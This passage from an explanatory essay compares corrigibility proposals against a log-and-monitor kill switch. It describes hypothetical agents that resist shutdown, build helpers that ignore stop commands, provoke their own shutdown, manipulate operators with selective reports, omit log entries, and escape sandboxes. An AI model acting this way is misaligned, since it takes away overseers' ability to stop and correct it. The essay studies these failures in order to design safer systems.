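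The drawback is that the agent acts as if nobody will ever press the button. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this kind of behaviour "effective disbelief". Their example is an agent that gets a fixed reward whenever a coin lands heads. It will bet on tails at any odds, because losing the bet doesn't reduce that reward. An agent with the 2015 utility function ignores any harm that would happen only after a press.

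### Helpers that keep running

This disregard matters as soon as the agent builds something. Suppose the coffee agent needs a helper program to order beans. It could write one that stops on command, or one that is slightly quicker to write but keeps ordering beans after the agent has shut down. With invented numbers, the formula gives:

| | Helper that stops | Helper that keeps running |
|---|---|---|
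| Normal utility if nobody presses | 10 | 10.01 |
| Shutdown utility after a press | 1 | −1,000 |
| Correction f | 9 | 1,010.01 |
| Total after a press | 10 | 10.01 |

The agent chooses the helper that keeps running because doing so gains it 0.01. Under the shutdown utility function, that choice is a disaster, but the correction cancels the entire loss. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens no matter how small the gain or how large the loss. In their example, an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines respond to the shutdown button.

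So the formula fails the requirement that successors obey shutdown commands. Arbital describes the same flaw in a version of Armstrong's original proposal and traces it to the minus sign in front of the shutdown utility. Because of that sign, anything that makes shutdown go worse also raises the agent's compensation. A self-modifying agent could therefore delete its own shutdown function, and the larger compensation would offset the loss.

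The flaw is hard to remove because two of the five requirements conflict. An agent that works exactly like a normal maximiser until someone presses the button will choose the helper that takes fewer resources to build, since a normal maximiser would. Preventing this requires deciding how much normal work the agent should sacrifice to keep its successors under control. Soares and colleagues point out that the agent shouldn't put this control above everything else, because it might then use its resources to check over and over that it could still shut down.

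Koen Holtman is more optimistic, arguing in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) that an agent with a balancing term in its utility has an incentive to protect its reward function, and that its successors will therefore keep the shutdown behaviour the function contains. But *Corrigibility Transformation* finds that this approach has trouble when the agent's model of the world includes itself and the shutdown signals. An agent that could design its own successors would probably have such a model.

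### Pressing the button after bad news

The correction can also give the agent a reason to shut itself down. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. It can simply watch the coin, or it can first build a small arm that will press its shutdown button if the coin lands tails. It compares the two options by the normal utility it expects if nobody and nothing presses the button:

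watching: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

building the arm: 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10

With the arm in place, the coin still lands tails half the time, but the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the average for "no press" includes only heads. When the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button and the correction raises the agent's score to 10, so the agent builds the arm.

The same reasoning applies however unlikely the good outcome is. An agent could stake everything on a one-in-a-million chance and arrange its own shutdown in every other case. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit itself to destructive behavior whenever it got bad news, so that people would press the button for it. It would also have a reason to disable anything that might shut it down after good news, including, according to Soares and colleagues, the programmers' inclinations.

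The example depends partly on the agent learning about the coin and the button at the same moment, so that one correction covers both results. Armstrong's 2010 formula sets a separate correction for each history. If the agent had already seen tails, the correction would give it only what it could expect after tails, which is nothing, and the arm would be useless. The agent might still be able to make the button depend on information it hadn't seen yet.

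In the log-and-monitor scheme, the coffee agent could arrange for a self-destruct entry to appear whenever a bean delivery failed to arrive. A monitor that checked the operator's signature would reject a forged entry, but it would accept a genuine command that the agent had provoked the operator into sending.

Soares and colleagues compare the agent's mistake to a flaw that the philosopher David Lewis criticized in evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how good the news of taking it would be. They suggest that the agent should instead reason about what the button causes. Jessica Taylor developed this idea into causal indifference. As Carey and Everitt describe it, the agent imagines someone setting the instruction from outside, once to "carry on" and once to "shut down". It adds its expected normal utility in the first case to its expected shutdown utility in the second, and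 it doesn't treat the imagined instruction as evidence about anything else.

This removes the agent's reason to prefer the arm. If someone sets the instruction to "carry on", the coin is as likely to land tails with the arm as without it, so both options are worth 5. The agent also now chooses the helper that stops, which scores 10 + 1 = 11, over the one that keeps running, which scores 10.01 − 1,000 = −989.99.

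Another remedy is to make the agent's reward depend on something it can't influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine a robot that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at a concert and later earns rewards for serving drinks to people who wear them. It gives everybody a wristband so that it can sell more drinks. Human staff also check the identity documents of 1% of the people the robot hasn't checked. If the reward for serving drinks depends only on those checks, the robot does best by giving wristbands and drinks to the people it believes are adults, because it can't change the age on anyone's documents. A kill switch would need an equivalent test of the operator's wishes that the agent can't influence, and such a test is much harder to find than a test of someone's age.

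### Interruptions that an agent doesn't learn to avoid

Agents that learn by trial and error raise a separate problem, because they may learn that the button reduces their reward. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of its task, a trip outside earns only 0.5 on average, so it learns to stay indoors, even though its designers consider the boxes outside more important.

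Orseau and Armstrong's solution is for the interruption to take control of the robot's actions for a while, without altering what it observes. Whether this works depends on how the robot learns, as it did in Langlois and Everitt's tests. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table of estimates of how much each action is worth in each situation. After every step, they move the estimate for the last action towards a target:

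Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest estimate in the new situation)

Sarsa: r + γ × (the estimate for the action that actually comes next)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

Suppose γ is almost 1 and we ignore everything after the first box. When the robot steps outside, half the time an interruption makes it stop there, which is worth 0. Q-learning still gives stepping outside a value of about 1, because carrying a box is the best action available there. Sarsa averages over the actions actually taken, which gives about 0.5. This is less than the 0.6 for sorting boxes, so the Sarsa robot stays inside.

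Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning eventually acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, and that Sarsa may not. In their example of Sarsa failing, the agent settles for a reward of 0.9 per step where nobody can interrupt it, instead of 1 per step where somebody can. A small change to Sarsa fixes this and makes it work much like the Virtual Sarsa that Langlois and Everitt tested. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a similar result for an idealised agent that can learn to act well in any computable, deterministic environment, and offer it as a counterexample to the idea that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown.

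*The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that these guarantees hold only for particular learning algorithms, and only in the limit. The proof for Q-learning requires the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, which it can't do if interruptions always stop it at the same point. The button therefore has to fail some of the time, though less and less often. Under one schedule in the paper, a press at step t works with probability 1 − c/log t, where c is at most 1. If c is 1, the agent would still ignore about 7% of presses at its millionth step. A smaller c would make failures rarer but give the agent fewer chances to explore.

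The setting also excludes much of what makes a kill switch difficult. The agents don't reason about themselves or change their own code, as Arbital points out, so the results cover whether an agent resists the button but not whether it would keep the button working. The interruptions are temporary, whereas an agent that stops for good has no later steps to learn from. Orseau and Armstrong leave open how to handle an interruption that the agent knows is coming, such as a shutdown at 2 a.m. every night. People would want the agent to finish or pause its work beforehand, but an agent that acts as if no interruption will come has no reason to.

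*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows that interrupting one agent changes what the others learn, because the rewards for their actions depend partly on what it does. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the agents can solve this problem by discarding what they experienced during interruptions, if they can tell when one has occurred. Orseau and Armstrong had warned that discarding interrupted experience is likely to bias a single agent's learning, so the method may not work in other settings.

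### An indifferent agent and its log

A designer who combines utility indifference with the log-and-monitor scheme has to choose which event the agent is indifferent to. If the agent is indifferent to the operator's command, it will shut itself down when the command arrives, and the log and monitor become a backup. If it is indifferent to being cut off by the monitor, it has no incentive to prevent the cut-off, but no incentive to shut itself down either.

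The second choice makes it much easier to get the agent to write the log entry. In the earlier example with a 95% reliable monitor, the designer needed a penalty of at least 7.5 to deter silence. If the correction makes shutdown worth 10, the same as carrying on, then logging is worth 10. Silence is worth 9 because it takes 1 unit of effort, so any penalty above zero is enough to deter it.

But a tiny disadvantage can also reverse the decision. Suppose writing the entry takes 0.01 away from making coffee, and staying silent takes nothing away. The agent will stay silent to avoid that loss, even though it has nothing against being shut down. The override games in Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* showed the same brittleness. Carey also considers having the agent defer to the human whenever it is exactly indifferent, but an agent that is always indifferent to shutdown would then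 defer at every point where it could shut down, and would lose its autonomy.

A perfect monitor also makes the correction undefined. The correction depends on what the agent would expect if it wrote the entry and nothing stopped it. If an entry always leads to the cut-off, that case never occurs, so there is nothing to average and the calculation divides by zero, a problem Armstrong warned about.

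The larger gap is that an agent indifferent to the cut-off has no reason to maintain the kill switch. If the monitor crashes and reporting the fault would take the coffee agent a minute, it has no reason to report it. If the log takes up disk space the agent could use, it has a small reason to delete the log. Carey and Everitt say that such agents need not have any incentive to preserve equipment that people use only for shutdown, or to make sure that they receive the right instructions. Thorstad leaves the repair of safety measures out of the shutdown problem, which is a fair way to narrow a question in philosophy, but somebody still has to repair the separate parts of a real kill switch.

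Staff, rather than the agent, could test the monitor every week, and the designer could keep the log on a disk the agent has no use for, so that the agent would gain nothing by deleting it. *Corrigibility Transformation* similarly recommends, for its own method, that disrupting the shutdown equipment should always leave the agent at least slightly worse off. Both precautions are much more likely to work on an agent that is indifferent to shutdown than on one that is trying to stay on.

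Carey and Everitt work out when utility indifference is enough to keep a person in control. They prove that it is if four conditions hold:

1. The person still asks for shutdown whenever it is needed.
2. Whatever the agent does before the instruction, it is still able to obey afterwards.
3. Every possible instruction has some chance of being the one the person gives.
4. Shutting the agent down never leaves the person worse off than a neutral baseline.

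The agent breaks the second condition if it builds a helper that can't stop, or lets the monitor fail when nothing else can stop it. Even when all four conditions hold, the proof covers only the instructions the person actually gives, not those they might have given in other circumstances.

Causal indifference requires less, only that the agent has some way of acting that keeps obedience possible. The agent has a reason to act that way because it always gives weight to the imagined case in which someone tells it to shut down. If its shutdown utility function heavily penalised continuing to run after that instruction, a causally indifferent coffee agent would have a reason to report the broken monitor.

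Neither kind of indifference ensures the first condition. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, a person wants the agent to shut down in half of cases, and normally asks it to in exactly those cases. The agent can manipulate the person, which earns it a little extra reward and sometimes keeps the person from asking. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the person, then obey whatever instruction they receive. The person's expected utility is −0.25, compared with 0 if the agent had shut down.

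These agents prevent the shutdown command as a side effect of something they do for another reason, not to avoid shutdown. The coffee agent might send its operator only cheerful reports because they get its bean orders approved faster. An operator who never learned that the machine was scalding people would not send the command, so the log and monitor would have nothing to act on, even if both worked perfectly.

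## Other corrigibility proposals compared with external monitoring

An agent indifferent to shutdown may still mislead its operator, because it gains nothing from the operator's judgement. Other proposals give the agent a reason to value that judgement, remove its preferences about how long it runs, make shutdown its goal, or rank obedience above its task. All four approaches change what the agent wants, which the log-and-monitor scheme doesn't do.

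### A shutdown command as information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the off-switch game, in which a robot decides whether to take an action that may help or harm a person. The robot can disable its off switch and act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is.

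Suppose the office coffee agent is thinking of cleaning the machine with a strong acid. It believes there is a 60% chance that this is worth 10 to the operator, and a 40% chance that it is worth −10 because the acid would ruin the machine. The operator knows which is true. The agent's options are then worth:

acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

switching itself off: 0

waiting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

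Waiting is best because the operator will stop the agent exactly when the acid would do damage. More generally, if U is the action's value to the operator, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than E[U] or 0. The agent treats a shutdown command as evidence that the action is harmful, so it has a reason to keep the switch working.

A more reliable monitor gives an ordinary agent more reason not to write the log entry. An agent in the off-switch game would prefer a reliable monitor, because shutdown prevents an outcome it rates at −10. But this agent would also stop when told to, so its operator wouldn't need the log.

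Whether the agent waits depends on how it compares the operator's judgement with its own. If the operator decides correctly with probability q, waiting is worth 10q − 4, and the agent waits only if q is at least 0.6. An agent that was 99% sure the acid was safe would wait only for an operator who was right at least 99% of the time. Agents tend to become more confident as they learn, so the incentive to wait may be weakest when an agent is confidently wrong, like Carey's agents with the sign error.

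Soares and colleagues also doubt that uncertainty is enough to make an agent accept correction. They imagine an agent that aims to maximise everybody's internal satisfaction, and whose programmers plan to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The agent is uncertain enough to investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist shutdown, because shutdown would stop it from drugging people. It is uncertain about the facts, but the programmers' mistake is in the rule it uses to interpret them.

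The result also depends on what the person and the assistant each know. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) discusses a version of the game by Garber and colleagues in which each sees only part of the situation. Giving the person more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant less willing to wait, because the decision to wait itself conveys information. Conitzer raises the practical difficulty that people have to judge correctly when an AI should stop, and then act on that judgement even though they may want to keep benefiting from the AI.

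Thorstad is more hopeful, and uses the same idea to answer Thornley's First Theorem. According to this theorem, an agent will try to prevent a button press if it prefers the button to stay unpressed. But the theorem describes the agent's preferences before anyone has made a request. A request changes the agent's beliefs, as in the off-switch game, and also means that blocking the button would go against what someone has asked. An agent that cares about people's wishes may be willing to block a button nobody has mentioned, but not after someone has asked it to stop. It would then violate the theorem's condition that the agent doesn't care about the tampering itself.

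This is a good reply once someone has made a request. It helps less with an agent that avoids requests, such as the delivery robot that stays out of radio range, because that agent has not yet received any new information.

### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley uses theorems to search for a solution. Each one shows that an agent meeting certain conditions will interfere with its shutdown button, so a designer needs to find a condition that a useful agent could violate.

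The Second Theorem explains why ordinary preferences are a problem. One of its conditions is completeness, meaning that for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Its other conditions are that the agent's preferences are consistent (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C) and don't depend on which other options are available.

Suppose an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts in a run that may be short or long. For two runs of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. If it is indifferent between a short run with 2 facts and a long run with 2 facts, it must prefer a long run with 3 facts to that short run. It can therefore be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of them. In the other 30 or more,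 it prefers one of the two runs, and by the First Theorem it will try to prevent or cause a button press when that makes the preferred run more likely. By the Third Theorem, a patient agent will give up something it values to do so.

Thornley's proposed solution is to give up completeness. Someone may be unable to choose between a job as a nurse and a job as a pilot, and still be unable to choose after the hospital offers another £100 a year. This isn't indifference, because an indifferent person would take the £100. Thornley calls it a preferential gap. The proposed agent has such a gap between any two runs of different lengths, but has ordinary preferences between runs of the same length. (Utility indifference gives up a different condition, that preferences don't depend on what else is on offer.)

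The agent also needs a rule for choosing when it doesn't know how long it will run. The proposal is that it should prefer one option to another if that option does at least as well for every possible length of run, and better for at least one. Suppose the coffee agent makes 10 cups a day, and tampering with its switch would take the time it needs to make one cup:

| | Leave the switch alone | Tamper with it |
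|---|---|---|
| Cups if the agent stops after one day | 10 | 9 |
| Cups if the agent stops after two days | 20 | 19 |
| Chance that it stops after one day | 90% | 10% |
| Average number of cups | 11 | 18 |

An agent that maximises the average will tamper with the switch. Under the proposed rule, the agent compares the options one length at a time, finds that tampering loses a cup at every length, and leaves the switch alone.

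Thorstad describes recent training results from Carissa Cullen and colleagues, a group that includes Thornley. They trained agents to move around small grids collecting coins, where pressing a button made the run longer. The agents earned less reward if they kept choosing runs of the same length. The researchers scored them on two measures:

- Neutrality is −Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length), which is highest when the agent chooses every length equally often. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and a 99-to-1 split scores 0.08.
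- Usefulness is the number of coins the agent collects, as a share of the most it could have collected in a run of that length, averaged over its runs.

The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures. Thorstad objects that the usefulness score does not reflect a high "safety tax", a loss of performance in exchange for safety. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long run yields 101, an ordinary agent will choose the long run. A neutral agent will choose each length half the time and collect 51 coins on average, yet its usefulness score can still be perfect. The loss grows without limit as the long run becomes more valuable. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness.

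Some of this loss in performance is acceptable to the designer of a kill switch. The designer wants an agent that won't extend its own run to get more done, and the operator can still extend the run when that is worthwhile.

A neutral agent's random choices are more worrying. In the grids, such an agent presses the button that lengthens its run about half the time. The rule against tampering applies when tampering has a downside for the agent and each length remains possible whatever the agent does. If tampering would fully determine whether the agent ran for one day or two, the agent would have no preference either way and might tamper.

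The proposal also doesn't give the agent a reason to help with its own shutdown. If the coffee agent would get slightly less coffee by writing a log entry than by staying silent, silence would be better for every length of run, so the agent would stay silent. Thornley assumes that pressing the button sends a signal that shuts the agent down. These agents therefore fit better with a cut-off that works directly than with one that depends on the agent writing a log entry.

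### Agents that want to shut down

Another approach is to make shutdown the agent's goal. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an early model by Martin and colleagues in which the agent heads for a "death" state that it can't leave. An agent like this doesn't resist a kill switch, but it won't do any work if it can shut down immediately.

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson suggest giving a shutdown-seeking agent access to its shutdown button in exchange for completing tasks. Conitzer develops this idea and also suggests giving the agent useful work as a secondary goal, to pursue if it can't shut itself down. A weak agent would do the work because it had no better option, while an agent with dangerous abilities would use them to reach the button.

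Conitzer's design puts one sandbox inside another. A sandbox is an enclosure that limits what a program can reach. The agent works in the inner sandbox, which is deliberately weak, and a simple, reliable shutdown button sits just outside it. The outer sandbox is as strong as the designers can make it. Every dangerous ability should give the agent an easy way to reach the button. If the danger is unrestricted internet access, the designers could set up a public web page that shuts the agent down as soon as it visits. If the danger is manipulation, they could let the agent reach the button by solving puzzles about what other people are thinking, which should be easier than manipulating someone.

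An agent that wants to set off a tripwire could solve a problem that a log and monitor can't, because nobody has to notice that the agent has become dangerous. An ordinary tripwire depends on detecting signs of danger, which an AI may be trying to hide.

The design fails if the designers overlook a dangerous ability or make the shutdown button too hard to reach. An agent that could manipulate people but couldn't reach the button might frighten its operator into shutting it down, which would violate the third corrigibility requirement. Conitzer also worries that, before shutting down, the agent might create other powerful AI systems to make sure its shutdown succeeded, or delay while it rearranged the world in favour of its plan. If its training had taught it to complete every objective, it might put off shutting down until it had finished its secondary task.

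The people involved could also defeat the design. After each shutdown, they might strengthen the inner sandbox and restart the agent, until it could do serious damage before it reached the button. Or they might come to depend on an agent that worked for years before escaping the inner sandbox. Perez objects that the proposal assumes developers would stop building stronger AI after such a shutdown, which no engineer can guarantee.

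This agent would be a poor fit for the log-and-monitor scheme because it would also record commands that nobody had sent or, if the monitor checked signatures, try to get someone to send a real one.

### Ranking obedience above the task

A designer could also tell the agent that nothing its task can offer justifies disobedience. Perez cites a proof by Alessio Benavoli and colleagues that an ordinary utility scale can't express this, because the penalty for disobeying would have to be infinitely larger than any reward. Nayebi avoids the need for an infinite penalty by limiting how much the task can be worth. The agent has five separate utility functions, in order of priority:

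1. Deference: wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. Switch access: leave the chance that the off switch works unchanged.
3. Truthfulness: say only true things.
4. Low impact: avoid changing what can still happen, as measured by a set of other goals.
5. The task itself.

The agent multiplies each of the five scores by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the task can be worth anything from −10 to 10 and has a weight of 1, while deference has a weight of 80. Waiting for approval then scores 80 and acting without it scores −80. By acting without approval, the agent could gain at most 20 on the task but would lose 160 on deference. Nayebi also requires gaps between the other weights, and proves that in a single round the best policy always waits, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and otherwise does its task.

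The proof holds even if the person sometimes makes mistakes, which is an advantage over the off-switch game, where the agent defers only if it trusts the person's judgement. But the agent defers by asking permission for everything. If the coffee agent made 500 decisions a day, its operator would have to approve all 500 and would probably soon stop reading the requests. Nayebi also proves that a corrigible agent can do more harm than good on average. Ruling this out requires that the person be vigilant, as Carey and Everitt define it, and that shutdown be harmless on average.

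Truthfulness doesn't rule out misleading reports either, since an agent could report only good news, all of it true. Nayebi relies on the low-impact score to block misleading statements that would lead to irreversible outcomes, so that score must have a large weight. If the task score can vary by 20 and the smallest impact that should count is 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, the low-impact score must have more than 20,000 times the weight of the task score.

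The switch-access score compares the chance that the switch will work after the agent's action with the chance that it would work if the agent did nothing, and penalises a difference in either direction. This stops the agent from disabling a working switch, but it also penalises the agent for repairing a broken one, even though a corrigible agent should make that repair.

A further theorem covers agents that act over many steps and create subagents with the same ranked values, but its conditions are very strict. Nayebi multiplies a score by γ, a number below 1, for each step the agent has to wait for it. The theorem requires three safety margins, which measure how far the higher priorities outweigh the lower ones, to be larger than

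2Mγ / (1 − γ),

where M is the sum of the four safety weights plus the most the task can add. The smallest of those four weights is the one on low impact. One of the margins is always less than that weight, while M is more than four times as large as it. So γ/(1 − γ) has to be less than 1/8, which means γ has to be less than 1/9.

An agent this impatient would give up something worth 1 now only for something worth more than 9 at the next step. It would be of little use for long jobs, which is the trade-off between patience and safe shutdown that Thornley identified. The theorem's limit on the probability of failure also rises steeply with the number of steps. With γ at 0.1, the limit is 111 times as high for three steps as for one, and more than a billion times as high for ten. The agent may fail much less often in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

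A developer would also need a way to measure each of the five values. The 2025 version of Nayebi's paper suggests measuring truthfulness with existing tests of factual accuracy, and deference by the probability that a language model produces a stop marker. It notes that the signals for truthfulness and low impact work for short chats, but that agents working for hours would need richer data. The February 2026 version cautions that the results are not "a turn-key solution for current LLMs".

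### A narrower shutdown problem

These proposals pay a price in performance for obedience, so it matters how much obedience people need. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, published in June 2026, Thorstad replaces the shutdown button with any request to shut down and limits the problem to catastrophes. Thorstad's "catastrophic shutdown problem" is to design an agent that:

1. shuts down on request when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction;
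2. doesn't try to prevent such requests in those circumstances;
3. otherwise pursues its goals competently.

Under this definition, a model that keeps solving maths problems after a shutdown notice hasn't failed, because nothing terrible follows. Thorstad argues that neither experiments like that nor the existing theorems show the narrower problem to be hard. One of those theorems, by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, concerns an agent in a situation that its training never covered. It assumes that the agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training, so the agent probably won't choose shutdown, which is only one option among many. Thorstad replies that modern AI systems do apply what they have learned to new situations, so that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

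The narrower definition suits Thorstad's purpose of assessing arguments that AI threatens humanity's existence, but a kill switch needs a broader one. An operator needs to be able to stop a coffee machine that scalds people, even though that isn't an existential catastrophe. An agent that met only the narrower definition could also refuse a command because it didn't believe a catastrophe was coming, but the operator may have sent the command because the agent's judgement had failed.

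### Restraint or better incentives

Soares and colleagues would object to the log-and-monitor scheme even if its monitor and cut-off had never failed. They argue against building a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot" because the agent has a reason to keep searching for a way around its restraints, and people will be harmed if it finds one. In their view, building such an agent is a mistake even if its programmers expect the search to fail, and they should instead build one that doesn't search at all. The programmers may also be wrong to expect failure, since an agent smarter than they are could get around limits that looked solid to them. Soares and colleagues consider corrigibility important enough that a project that can't produce corrigible agents should probably be abandoned.

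Perez, a law professor, starts from the same difficulty in *The Law of Stop* but concludes that if nobody can guarantee a stop from inside the agent, the law has to require safeguards outside it. Some should limit what the agent can do before anyone needs to stop it, and others should work without its cooperation. Perez separates the AI model from the program that runs it. To send an email, the model only produces a request, and the program that holds the email account sends the email. Likewise, a model's plan to avoid shutdown has no effect until a program carries it out. People can stop that program by revoking a credential or cutting a connection, whatever the model writes.

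This is a strong case for an external cut-off, but it doesn't support the log entry. Perez wants controls that the agent "cannot alter, disable, or circumvent", and an agent can circumvent the log-and-monitor scheme by leaving one line out of the log. A direct connection from the operator to the cut-off would come much closer to that standard, but it still might not meet it, since the agents in the Hugging Face breach escaped an environment that was supposed to contain them.

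Perez also argues that a kill switch is as much an institution as a device. A law about stopping AI has to settle what people can stop, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it and whose knowledge counts. Even a simple stop button can fail because no one presses it. In February 2026, a man was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston. People walked past for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee pressed the marked button, and the man later died.

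Of the 40 sets of AI rules and policies that Perez examined, only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may restart. Perez also studied incidents where somebody could have stopped the AI but nobody did. What was missing was mostly the legal authority to act in cases of harms such as deepfakes and fraud, and mostly the technical means in cases of physical harms and AI agents. Perez proposes a duty to maintain a way of stopping an agent at each place where that is possible, emergency powers over the infrastructure that agents run on, and backup measures in case a stop fails.

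Perez also reviews evidence of agents that obey too readily. One agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. The agent was trying to obey but had no reliable way to check who was giving the order, so better incentives wouldn't have prevented this.

Designers can combine restraint with better incentives. Conitzer points out that they can add a shutdown goal as a failsafe on top of other safety techniques. Nayebi shows that no general procedure can verify an agent after an attacker has altered it, and lists "layered incentives, detection, and response" among the practical alternatives. The case for layers is that separate mechanisms are less likely to fail at the same time.

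Adding an external cut-off to corrigibility training makes a failed shutdown less likely, but how much less depends on whether one failure leads to the other. Suppose 90% of agents trained to be corrigible obey a shutdown command, and an external cut-off stops 97% of agents. If the two failures were unrelated, only 0.3% of commands would fail (0.1 × 0.03). But the agents that disobey are also the most likely to attack the cut-off. If it stops only half of them, 5% of commands will fail, about 17 times as many. That is still lower than the 10% failure rate of corrigibility training alone, or the 50% failure rate of the cut-off alone if every agent resisted it.

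The corrigibility proposals also need something outside the agent. The person in the off-switch game needs a working switch, and Thornley's agents need a signal that reliably stops them. Conitzer's design depends on its sandboxes and button, and Nayebi's proofs assume that an order to switch off succeeds. Better incentives would make these parts much easier to protect, because the agent would have less reason to attack them.

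The table compares the log-and-monitor scheme and the four proposals against the five requirements for corrigibility. The evidence for the proposals comes from theory and small experiments, and none of it shows that they work in deployed models.

| | Log-and-monitor scheme | Off-switch game | Thornley's agents | Shutdown-seeking agents | Nayebi's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stops on command | Only if the agent writes the entry and the monitor and cut-off work | Yes, if it trusts the person's judgement enough | Only if the command triggers a working cut-off | Yes | Yes |
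| 2. No incentive to prevent the command | No | Yes, if it trusts the person's judgement enough | Yes, if prevention has a cost and every run length stays possible | Yes | Yes |
| 3. No incentive to cause the command | Yes | Yes, unless it expects its work to do harm | Yes, if causing it has a cost and every run length stays possible | No | Yes |
| 4. Successors obey too | No | Not covered | Not covered | Not guaranteed | Yes, if they inherit the ranking |
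| 5. Otherwise does its normal work | Yes | Yes, but may wait for approval | Yes, but gives up gains from running longer | Yes, until it can reach the button | Yes, but needs approval for each action |
| Main assumption | The agent can't avoid commands or leave out the entry | The agent wants what the person wants, and the person judges well | Training can produce the right gaps in its preferences | Every dangerous ability gives it an easy way to shut down | Developers can measure all five values accurately |
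| Evidence so far | None for the whole scheme, but companies use similar monitors and cut-offs | Theory | Theory and small experiments | Theory | Theory |
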